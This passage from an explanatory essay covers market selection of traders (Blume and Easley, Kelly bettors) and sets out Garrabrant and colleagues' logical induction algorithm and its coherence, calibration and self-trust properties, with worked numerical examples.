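u_i′/u_1′ = constant × (β_1^t P_1)/(β_i^t P_i).

Here P_i is the probability that trader i gave to everything that happened up to day t, and β_i is her discount factor, the weight she puts on tomorrow's consumption relative to today's. If she predicts worse than trader 1 and is no more patient, the right-hand side eventually grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so trader 1's marginal utility can't approach zero. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if her consumption approaches zero.

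When each day's outcome is an independent draw, Blume and Easley's survival index is ln β_i − D_i. D_i is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's belief, which is how much her average daily logarithmic loss exceeds that of a perfectly informed forecaster. Every trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes.

A patient trader with inaccurate beliefs can outlast an impatient trader with accurate ones. If an event has a true frequency of 0.5, a trader who believes 0.6 has an excess loss of 0.020 a day. With a discount factor of 0.98, her index is −0.041. A trader who knows the true frequency but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. The accurate trader has the lower index, so he vanishes and the price converges to 60 cents.

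Among equally patient Bayesian traders who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that their share of wealth falls toward zero. If two traders have logarithmic utility and one has an extra unknown to estimate, that trader's wealth relative to the other's shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so after 10,000 days it has fallen by a factor of about 100.

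If total wealth grows or shrinks fast enough, the argument from marginal utilities fails and attitudes to risk matter again. The failure in incomplete markets is more striking. Blume and Easley describe an asset that is certain to double an investor's money. One trader knows this, but another believes it will triple the money. The optimist saves more because of his mistake, and the well-informed trader can't bet against him because the market sells no separate claim on the outcome he expects. By the tenth date she has only about 2.5% of their combined wealth, and her share keeps falling towards zero. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that a trader with accurate beliefs can lose almost all her share of the wealth if the market gives her no way to bet on them.

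J. Bradford DeLong and colleagues gave another reason for doubt in 1991. Overconfident traders take more risk and may earn more on average, so a lucky few might get rich fast enough for the group to thrive. Blume and Easley reply that this calculation lets the number of traders go to infinity before the number of days. In their own model, with any fixed number of traders, eventually no lucky ones are left and the group's share of wealth goes to zero.

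Someone who builds a market to represent a single reasoner can avoid most of these problems. Its traders needn't consume anything, so none becomes richer than the others by saving more. Total wealth can stay fixed, and shares for and against each event let any trader bet against any other. These choices don't ensure that the market contains an accurate trader. If all the traders are Kelly bettors with fixed, incorrect beliefs, the price converges to the belief with the smallest excess loss, provided no other belief ties with it.

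### Two traders who are equally wrong

Suppose an event happens with a true frequency of 0.5, and two Kelly bettors with $50 each believe its probability is 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each time the event happens and divided by 1.5 each time it doesn't. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore moves up or down by 0.405 with equal probability.

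This is a symmetric random walk, which returns to its starting point infinitely often and passes every level in both directions. Each trader will therefore hold more than 99% of the money infinitely often, and less than 1% infinitely often. A surplus of 12 outcomes in a trader's favour is enough to bring that trader's share above 99%.

The traders survive only if they can divide their money without limit. If the smallest coin is a cent, one trader will have less than a cent once either outcome has occurred 23 more times than the other, which takes 529 rounds on average.

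The opening price of 50 cents is right, but the market doesn't keep it. After 10,000 rounds, the price has about a 94% chance of being within a cent of either 40 or 60. A Bayesian who considered only these two frequencies would behave the same way, becoming almost certain of one wrong hypothesis and later of the other. If a third Kelly bettor who believed 0.5 joined the market, even with very little money, her wealth would grow by about 2% a round on average relative to each of the others', and she would eventually own nearly everything.

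Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that with two or three possible outcomes, every trader who ties for the highest survival index survives. With four or more, a tied trader can vanish if her beliefs lie between those of the others and she is less patient but more accurate than they are. She does well against all of them only while the count of each outcome stays close to its expected value. The deviations from these expected counts follow a random walk, and with four or more outcomes the walk has at least three dimensions, so it eventually stops returning to the region where she does well.

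*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that even when selection works and picks the single most accurate trader, the market loses any accuracy it could gain by balancing opposite biases. The traders at 0.6 and 0.4 would together forecast perfectly if they kept equal wealth.

Whether such a balance can last depends on the traders' attitude to risk. *Betting, Selection, and Luck* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) studies pairs of bettors who look only one round ahead, and finds that one may be sure to win, both may survive, or luck may decide the winner. The criterion is based on how the poorer trader bets when the richer one sets the price. Suppose the price is close to 60 cents because the first trader has nearly all the money. Her position is the same as if she had spent 60% of her wealth on shares in the event and 40% on shares against it. If the second trader were a Kelly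 bettor, he would put 40% of his money on the event and 60% against it, which is equally far from the true frequency of 50%.

A more cautious trader, with twice a Kelly bettor's relative risk aversion, would split his money evenly, which matches the true frequency, so on average he gains on her. When she is the poorer one, she gains on him in the same way, so both survive. With half a Kelly bettor's risk aversion, he would put only 23% of his money on the event and fall further behind. Chance then determines which of the two ends up with all the money.

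## How does logical induction build a reasoner out of traders?

A bet on rain settles within a day, but a bet on a mathematical conjecture may take years to settle, and it never settles if no proof or disproof exists. In a Kelly market, money moves from worse forecasters to better ones when bets settle, so a market in mathematics needs another way to measure how well its traders are doing. Garrabrant and colleagues value each trader's holdings every day, under every combination of truth values that the proofs found so far allow.

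### Proofs and plausible worlds

Proofs enter the market through a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the set for day n, written D_n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The sentences come with no explanation of what they mean, so the reasoner may receive only a list of code numbers, such as "92,305 or 19,666 is true" and "8,517 is false".

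A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and treats "not", "and", "or" and "if" correctly. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true, but a plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. Early on, a plausible world may make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" true, because neither sentence is written as the negation of the other.

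The definition is this weak so that a computer can apply it. For any finite list of sentences, a program can check each combination of true and false and discard those that conflict with D_n. Discarding every mathematically impossible world would require logical omniscience. As D_n grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

### What a trader does

Each day, a trader produces a trading strategy, which gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means selling. The strategy may combine prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in price never makes the trade jump. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write out its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n.

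Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process confirms that 1+1=2, the four shares it bought are worth $4 in every plausible world and the three it sold of the second sentence are worth nothing. The trader owes at most $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, so it is ahead by at least 53 cents.

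If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation, ¬¬φ, costs 50, the double-negation trader mentioned earlier buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬φ for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader is left with 1 cent. In general, when the prices differ by δ dollars, it trades δ shares of each sentence and gains δ² dollars that day.

### Exploitation and the criterion

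A trader's plausible net worth on day n is the value of everything it has bought and sold so far, including cash, in some world that is plausible that day. The trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and all its shares are still worthless in some plausible world. On day 10 its ten shares are worth $10 in every plausible world, so its net worth is $5 and grows by 50 cents every day after that. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market.

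The lower bound excludes traders that profit only by taking ever larger risks. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and 1,000, risking a larger loss each time.

A trader can exploit a market without collecting on a share. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, a gain of at least $5. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, its net worth has no upper bound. These gains count even though a gambler couldn't spend them, because the bets are there to expose faults in the reasoner's beliefs, and it is a fault to give two sentences a combined probability of 50% when at least one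 must be true.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. In every plausible world, the double-negation trader's net worth is the sum of δ² over all the days so far. This sum is never negative, so the trader would exploit the market if the sum grew without bound. The criterion therefore requires the sum to stay bounded, which means the gap between the two prices must shrink to zero. It doesn't specify the bound, so it sets no date by which the gap must be small.

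The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that good reasoning about logic should have in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They designed the criterion to secure only two, that a program can compute the probabilities and that no efficient strategy can exploit them. The other ten follow, including coherence in the limit. Polynomial time is mostly a convenience. If the criterion covered only linear-time traders, the market would learn in the same way but pick up fewer patterns. The sentences can also describe things outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image.

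### Traders that see the combined prices

Most methods for combining experts take a weighted average of their forecasts. A Kelly market does this, and so does Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. These methods require every expert to give a probability for whatever comes next, but an expert who knows only that φ and ¬¬φ are equivalent can't give a probability for either.

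In logical induction, that expert can trade. Traders see the prices that result from everyone's bets, including their own, and can bet against any fault they recognise, so a trader can add knowledge to the market without predicting anything. The prices can come to satisfy many logical relations even if each trader checks only one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a merger of Solomonoff's framework with Haim Gaifman's work on coherent probabilities for logical sentences, and name the Kelly market as a close forerunner.

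Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, had already studied experts that respond to the combined forecast. The advice of these "second-guessing" experts depends continuously on the learner's own forecast. People tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, for example, so a useful second-guesser would move a person's forecast towards the middle. A fractional Kelly bettor, who blends her belief with the market price, is another case. Vovk proved that a learner with K second-guessing experts can keep its total logarithmic loss within ln K of the best expert's, the same bound as in a Kelly market with K equally rich traders. But these experts forecast one event at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast, whereas a trader in a logical inductor can bet on the relation between several sentences, and its gains count even if none of those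 sentences ever settles.

### Combining every efficient trader

The algorithm is designed to merge all the efficient traders into one and to set prices that always keep that trader from gaining much. If it can do both, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

To merge the traders, the algorithm must first list them. No program can reliably tell whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. When it runs a program on day n, it stops after the number of steps the polynomial allows for n. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, along with many useless ones.

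Simply adding up their trades would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. A subroutine called Budgeter prevents this by holding a trader to a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world, it compares what the trader would lose on today's trade with what it has left, which is b plus its net worth in that world. It then multiplies the whole trade by

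the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, loss / money left).

Suppose the budget is $5. In one plausible world, the trader has already lost $3 and would lose another $8 today, so it can afford only a quarter of the trade. In another, it has $4 left and would lose $6, so it can afford two thirds. Budgeter cuts the trade to a quarter. This uses up the whole budget in the first world, so Budgeter blocks all the trader's trades from the next day on. A trader whose losses never reach the budget trades exactly as it would without one. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave it unaffected.

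Nobody knows in advance which budget that is, so the next subroutine, TradingFirm, includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. Its strategy is

Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with budget b).

Trader k starts on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The sum still includes infinitely many copies of each active trader, one for each budget, but budgets above a certain size can't affect any trade made so far, so the program can add up those copies in one step.

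The weights limit the firm's total loss to $2, because a copy with budget b loses at most b dollars and Σ_k Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2. If one copy gains without limit, the firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on all the others. The firm therefore exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

These weights never change, but the amounts that traders can stake change as proofs arrive. A trader that has bought an unproved sentence could lose its money in some plausible world, so its budget limits how much it can buy. When the deductive process releases the sentence, the worlds in which it is false stop being plausible. Every share is now worth $1, and although no cash changes hands, the trader can stake its profits as well as its original budget. A trader that keeps selling the same sentence loses money in every remaining world until its budget runs out.

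### Finding the prices

The last subroutine, MarketMaker, receives the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. With only one sentence, this is easy to see. Suppose the firm contains two active traders. After weighting, one wants to buy 3(0.8 − p) shares at price p, and the other wants to buy 0.4 − p. Together they want

3(0.8 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 2.8 − 4p.

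This is zero at a price of 70 cents, where one trader buys 0.3 shares and the other sells 0.3. The firm as a whole holds nothing, so it gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false.

If the firm buys at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1. With a demand of 1.5 − p, for instance, the firm pays 50 cents for half a share, which can't be worth more than 50 cents. If the firm sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at zero, and the firm receives nothing for its shares. In every other case, the demand is positive at one price and negative at another. Because it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between.

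With many sentences, a change in one price can alter the demand for all the others, so MarketMaker can't treat them separately. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, since each price lies between 0 and 1. The theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Their map changes each price according to the rule

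new price = old price + shares demanded at the old prices,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Adding shares to prices is odd, as they admit, but it gives the right fixed point. A price stays the same only if the firm wants no shares of that sentence, wants to buy and the price is already $1, or wants to sell and the price is already zero. The firm can't profit on the sentence in any of these cases, so at a fixed point it can't profit in any world.

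The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. In the one-sentence example, applying the map repeatedly from 50 cents gives $1, then zero, then $1 again, and never reaches 70 cents. A fixed point may also be an irrational number, which the program can't represent exactly. MarketMaker therefore searches through every list of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm's trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It needs to check only finitely many combinations of true and false, because the firm trades finitely many sentences. On day 5 the tolerance is about 3 cents. A price of 69 cents would also be acceptable in the example that day, because the firm would buy 0.04 shares and gain at most 1.2 cents. By day 10 the tolerance is a tenth of a cent, so 69 cents would fail.

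MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process, because its guarantee covers all worlds, plausible or not. Proofs affect prices only through the firm. Its traders can work out proofs themselves, and their budgets depend on which worlds remain plausible.

Each day, TradingFirm produces a strategy and MarketMaker responds with prices, which are the reasoner's beliefs for that day. The firm's total gain is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is always less than $1, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

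The same argument limits how much each trader can gain. The firm gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on its other copies, so trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. The weights act much like starting wealth in a Kelly market, where a trader who begins with a fraction w of the money can multiply it by at most 1/w. So a trader far down the list may profit from the same mistake for a very long time. The search for prices is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

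### A sentence about its own price

The fixed-point argument fails if a trader's demand can jump, and self-referential sentences make this a real problem. Gödel's diagonal lemma lets us write a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself and to the program that computes the prices. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A share of χ is worth $1 if the market prices it below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and nothing if the market prices it at 50 cents or more.

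A trader that buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents at any price. By repeating the bet with a new sentence of this kind each time the last one settles, it would exploit every possible market, so no market could satisfy the criterion if such traders were allowed.

A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. It might buy one share at 49 cents or below, sell one at 51 or above, and change its demand steadily in between. At 50 cents it trades nothing. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. Continuity limits each trader's precision, because a small enough change in price hardly affects its trades. But other traders on the list respond more sharply, so the market has to bring the price ever closer to 50 cents.

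Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any threshold p between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". Their paradox resistance theorem is that the price of χ_n on day n converges to p as n grows. If the price were more than some fixed amount below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days that would all turn out to be worth $1. If it were more than some fixed amount above p on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that would all turn out to be worthless.

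The prices must also fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 cents and the price were always slightly below it. Every χ_n would then be true, and a trader could gain about 20 cents on each share it bought. The theorems instead imply that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are confident that the claim is true, it will be false, and vice versa, so your belief moves towards 80%.

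This doesn't make the reasoner right about each sentence. Anyone who calculates the day's price exactly can tell afterwards whether χ_n was true, and so whether a price of about 80 cents was about 20 cents too low or 80 cents too high. But whether χ_n is true depends on digits of the price that are too fine for any efficient trader to use.

### Defensive forecasting

MarketMaker's method for pricing a single sentence was already about ten years old. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game in which a player called Skeptic tries to discredit a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own probabilities. Each day Skeptic announces a continuous rule for how much to bet at every possible forecast. The forecaster then chooses a forecast at which Skeptic bets nothing, if there is one. Otherwise, the forecast is 1 if Skeptic would buy at every price and 0 if Skeptic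 would sell at every price. Skeptic's money therefore never increases, whatever happens.

The method turns laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. A law such as the law of large numbers corresponds to a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the law fails. If a forecaster defends against that strategy, the forecasts obey the law on any sequence of outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems similarly, by describing a trader that would profit without limit if the desired property failed.

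Vovk and colleagues tested one such forecaster on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The forecaster found each forecast by halving the interval between 0 and 1 ten times, which is far quicker than MarketMaker's search but works only for one event at a time. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose but stayed around 0.5 for a while.

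They also considered a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. This is almost the same as the sentence χ and has the same result. The forecasts approach 0.5, and an observer who can measure them only to finite precision can't detect any bias.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea further back, to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin. That paper covers events with many possible outcomes and uses a theorem closely related to Brouwer's. Levin's forecaster gives a probability to each complete outcome, so its forecasts always obey the probability axioms, whereas MarketMaker prices each sentence separately, and its prices on a given day may violate them.

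Vovk also describes an alternative to requiring continuous bets. The forecaster can choose its forecast at random from a very narrow range, so that a bettor whose demand jumps at 50 cents doesn't know in advance which side of 50 cents the forecast will fall on. However, the guarantee assumes that the outcome is fixed before the random choice, so it would not cover χ, which becomes true or false only when the final price is known.

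Logical induction mainly adds to defensive forecasting a way to count gains on bets that may never settle, and a trader, TradingFirm, that combines every efficient strategy. An example from *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows how much the choice of bettors matters. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the frequency of an event. A forecaster can pass by predicting each day, with certainty, whatever happened the day before. After T days its average forecast differs from the frequency by at most 1/T, even though every forecast may have been wrong. If the outcomes alternate, a trader that notices the pattern can win every bet against this forecaster. TradingFirm includes such a trader, along with one for every other pattern that an efficient program can detect.

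## Which coherence properties hold only in the limit?

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, that takes a whole number n, runs for a long time and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. That it always does so can't be proved from the axioms for all inputs at once. It can be proved for any single input, because a record of the program's run on that input amounts to a proof. The example shows what probabilities a logical inductor can assign to the possible values of prg(n) on day n, when the deductive process may not finish the calculation until, say, day 2^n.

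Some guarantees are exact but describe only the prices that the market approaches over infinite time. Others hold approximately from some day on, for any list of sentences that an efficient program can write out, but the theorems don't specify the day. Very few guarantees hold on every day.

| When it holds | Property | What it means for prg |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, in the limit | Convergence | The price of "prg(5) = 0" approaches a fixed value |
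| Exactly, in the limit | Coherence | Of the three possible outputs for input 5, the price of one approaches $1 and the others approach zero |
| Exactly, in the limit | Non-dogmatism | The limiting price of "prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2" is strictly between zero and $1 |
| Approximately, from some unknown day on | Provability induction | On day n, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" costs nearly $1 |
| Approximately, from some unknown day on | Affine coherence | On day n, the prices of the three possible outputs for input n sum to nearly $1 |
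| In the long run, with exceptions | Calibration | Of the sentences "prg(n) = 0" that cost about 30 cents on day n, about 30% are true, if that proportion settles down |
| Approximately, from some unknown day on | Introspection | On day n, the market is nearly certain whether "prg(n) = 0" costs more than 30 cents, unless the price is very close to 30 |
| Approximately, from some unknown day on | Self-trust | On day n, the price of "prg(n) = 0" is close to what the market expects it to be on day 2n |
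| Every day | Range | Every price is between zero and $1 |
| Every day, for the constructed algorithm | Limited gains | A trader with a given budget can't gain more than a fixed amount from the market's mistakes |

### Prices after infinite time

Suppose the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents infinitely often and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market without any information about the sentence. Because a trader's demand must be continuous, the trader in the proof buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. It still gains at least 10 cents a share. The argument works for any two different prices, so every price in a logical inductor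 must converge.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Gaifman showed in 1964 that probabilities are coherent if every theorem has probability 1, every disprovable sentence has probability 0, and the probabilities obey the addition rule for mutually exclusive sentences.

A theorem's price can't settle at 95 cents, because a trader could buy a share every day after the proof arrived and gain 5 cents each time. To exploit a violation of the addition rule, a trader has to trade several sentences together. Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other and settle at 30 and 40 cents, while "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Once the proofs rule out φ and ψ both being true, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If either is true, the trader receives $1 on the share it bought and owes $1 on one it sold; otherwise all three shares pay nothing. The trader keeps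 10 cents in every case and can repeat the trade every day.

Both traders start only after the prices have nearly settled and the proof has arrived. They don't have to work out when that is, because for every possible starting day there is a trader with that day built into its program, and the criterion fails if any one of them exploits the market. This keeps the arguments short, but they don't show how long prices take to become coherent.

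In the limit, the market's prices form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence. A bounded reasoner can't have this full coherence on any particular day. The property is weak on its own, because a reasoner can be right in the limit and useless until then. For example, a reasoner that prices every sentence at zero until a proof appears, and at $1 afterwards, ends up with the right price for every theorem but never predicts one. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. They consider the main advance of logical induction to be that its beliefs become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

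### Sentences that no proof settles

The general claim that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is true, but by assumption the axioms can't prove it. If they prove only truths, they can't disprove it either. By non-dogmatism, the limiting price of such a sentence is strictly between $0 and $1.

The price can't tend to zero, because a trader starting with $1 could then exploit the market. Suppose the trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price tended to zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares while spending less than $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1. The trader's plausible net worth would therefore have no upper limit, so it would exploit the market even though nobody ever paid it. A similar trader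 that sells shares keeps the price from approaching $1.

Coherence in the limit depends on valuing shares in plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, the market would only forecast whether each sentence is provable. An undecidable sentence and its negation would then both be worth nothing. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' rule, the limiting prices of the two sentences sum to $1.

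In the theorem's quantitative form, a sentence φ that the axioms don't refute has a limiting price of at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that writes out φ and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ. This guaranteed minimum is higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones. A logical inductor can also give a positive probability to infinitely many axioms all being true. One that starts from pure logic does so for the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, provided they are consistent. A reasoner that treated each of those axioms as an independent coin toss would give probability zero to all of them being true.

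The same openness lets the market learn about things other than mathematics. The language can include sentences b_1, b_2 and so on that the axioms do not constrain, each standing for one bit of an observed sequence. The market's limiting probability for any finite string of bits is then at least a fixed fraction C of the probability a universal predictor of Solomonoff's kind assigns it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the universal predictor's by at most ln(1/C), however long the string. However, this bound applies to the limiting prices, which the market never reaches in finite time.

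Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's belief in a general claim should approach certainty as it sees more of the claim's instances confirmed. Non-dogmatism prevents a logical inductor from meeting this requirement. It becomes nearly certain of each instance of the general claim about prg, but never approaches certainty about the claim itself, because the plausible worlds include some with "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and prg might output a 3 on one of those. No computable method can satisfy Gaifman's requirement while also being coherent in the limit.

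"Logical Induction" gives the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's day-n price for the claim that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays away from both $0 and $1 forever. Only the first price matters to someone who just wants to know whether a contradiction will turn up in practice.

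### Patterns the market learns before the proofs

A program lists a sequence of sentences efficiently if it writes out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. It doesn't have to determine whether the sentence is true. For example, it can quickly write "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" even if running prg on n would take longer than the age of the universe.

Under provability induction, if every sentence on such a list is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1. If every sentence is disprovable, the price tends to zero. The second requirement rules out a market that prices everything at $1, which would satisfy the first. If the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to confirm the sentence, and then buy the next underpriced one. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never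 have more than $1 at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that writes the list to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. They compare the market to his more rigorous colleague G. H. Hardy. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could trust new ones that were far beyond his ability to prove.

The deadline of day n for sentence n is arbitrary. A program that can list the sentences efficiently can also list only those in positions 1, 4, 9 and so on, so the market eventually gets sentence n² right by day n. The same is true for n³ or any other polynomial. By a companion theorem, the market also learns to keep such prices right on every later day.

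"prg(n) = 0" is harder, because it is true for some inputs and false for others. The market can still learn that exactly one of the three possible outputs must occur. If the prices of the three corresponding sentences summed to $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share of each, eventually owe exactly $1 and keep 10 cents. At first, all three sentences may be true in some plausible worlds, where the trader would owe $3, so it has to limit how many of these trades it has open at once. But each trade eventually succeeds, so the sum of the three prices on day n must tend to $1.

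Affine coherence extends this to every linear relation that an efficient program can list. If such a program lists groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true in each group, the market learns to give each group prices that sum to nearly $3, even if the prices don't distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. If prg(n) = 0 whenever a second program has an error on input n, the market learns to price "prg(n) = 0" at least as high as the sentence that the error occurs, to within a shrinking amount.

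Respecting these relations doesn't make the individual prices accurate. Suppose each output occurs a third of the time and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of inputs where the frequency is different. Then the price of each output on day n tends to 33 cents. If prg(n) is 2 more often when some quick calculation on n gives 17, the prices will come to reflect that. The criterion still allows someone with enough computing power to run prg in advance to make unlimited profits, since they would know every day which of the three shares would pay.

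### When calibration fails

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she gives an 80% chance turn out to be true. A logical inductor is calibrated in a weaker sense. Take an efficiently computable list of sentences that the axioms can decide, and suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is close to 80 cents infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. If it does not converge, the theorem guarantees only that it comes back close to 80% infinitely often.

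Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences in which the share of true ones keeps changing as the list grows. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster is true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and false otherwise. If nobody can predict these digits, the right probability for each sentence is 50%, and the market learns to give it. But when a cluster ends, it contains about 90% of the sentences so far. The share of true sentences is therefore at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one. An observer who checked the market's record at either point would think it badly calibrated, although it could not have done better.

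The market's record improves if it gets feedback in time. Suppose someone checks only sentences spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out whether each one is true before the market has to price the next. On these sentences, the difference between the average price and the proportion that are true tends to zero, even if that proportion doesn't converge.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true too rarely can raise the average by also giving 80% to some statements they know are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, in which an efficient rule chooses which sentences to count and can use the prices to do so. Whenever the average error on the chosen sentences converges, it converges to zero. So no such rule can select sentences whose prices are too high by 5 cents on average in the long run.

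### What the market believes about its own prices

Since a program computes the prices, the language of arithmetic can describe them. "On day n, the price of 'prg(n) = 0' is between 30 and 40 cents" is an ordinary sentence, so the market prices it too. The introspection theorem shows that this price tends to $1 on days when the sentence is true by at least a small margin, and to zero on days when it is false by at least that margin. The margin can shrink to zero over time, but it can't be zero from the start. Without it, the market would have to price some sentences about their own prices near $1 or zero, but the paradox theorem shows that those prices stay near the cutoff named in the sentence.

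The market can also form an expectation of a future price by averaging the prices of sentences such as "the price will be above 0", "the price will be above 0.1" and so on up to 0.9, using a finer scale each day. On day n, the price of the nth sentence on an efficient list tends to match the market's expectation of its price on day 2n, or on any later day whose number is easy enough to calculate. If the market regularly expected a price to rise from 40 cents to 60, a trader could buy now and sell later at a profit.

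A further property, self-trust, concerns conditional prices. Today's price for φ, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, tends to be at least 95 cents, even if φ's unconditional price is low today. The market's future confidence thus serves as evidence, much as someone might defer to the opinion she will hold after a month of study.

Given a sentence's later price, today's market should not always adopt it. Let φ be the sentence "on day 2n, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so today's price for φ conditional on that later price should be zero. The market does learn to price φ this way. If the condition is only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, today's conditional price is about 50 cents, because the market can't predict on which side the later price will fall. The self-trust theorem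 avoids the difficulty by using a slightly blurred threshold instead of a sharp one.

### Changing beliefs without conditioning

Bayesians usually update by conditioning. After learning E, a reasoner sets its probability for any claim H to its old probability of H given E. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) separates conditioning into the assumptions that the reasoner becomes completely certain of E, that its probabilities conditional on E stay the same, and that its beliefs never change in any other way.

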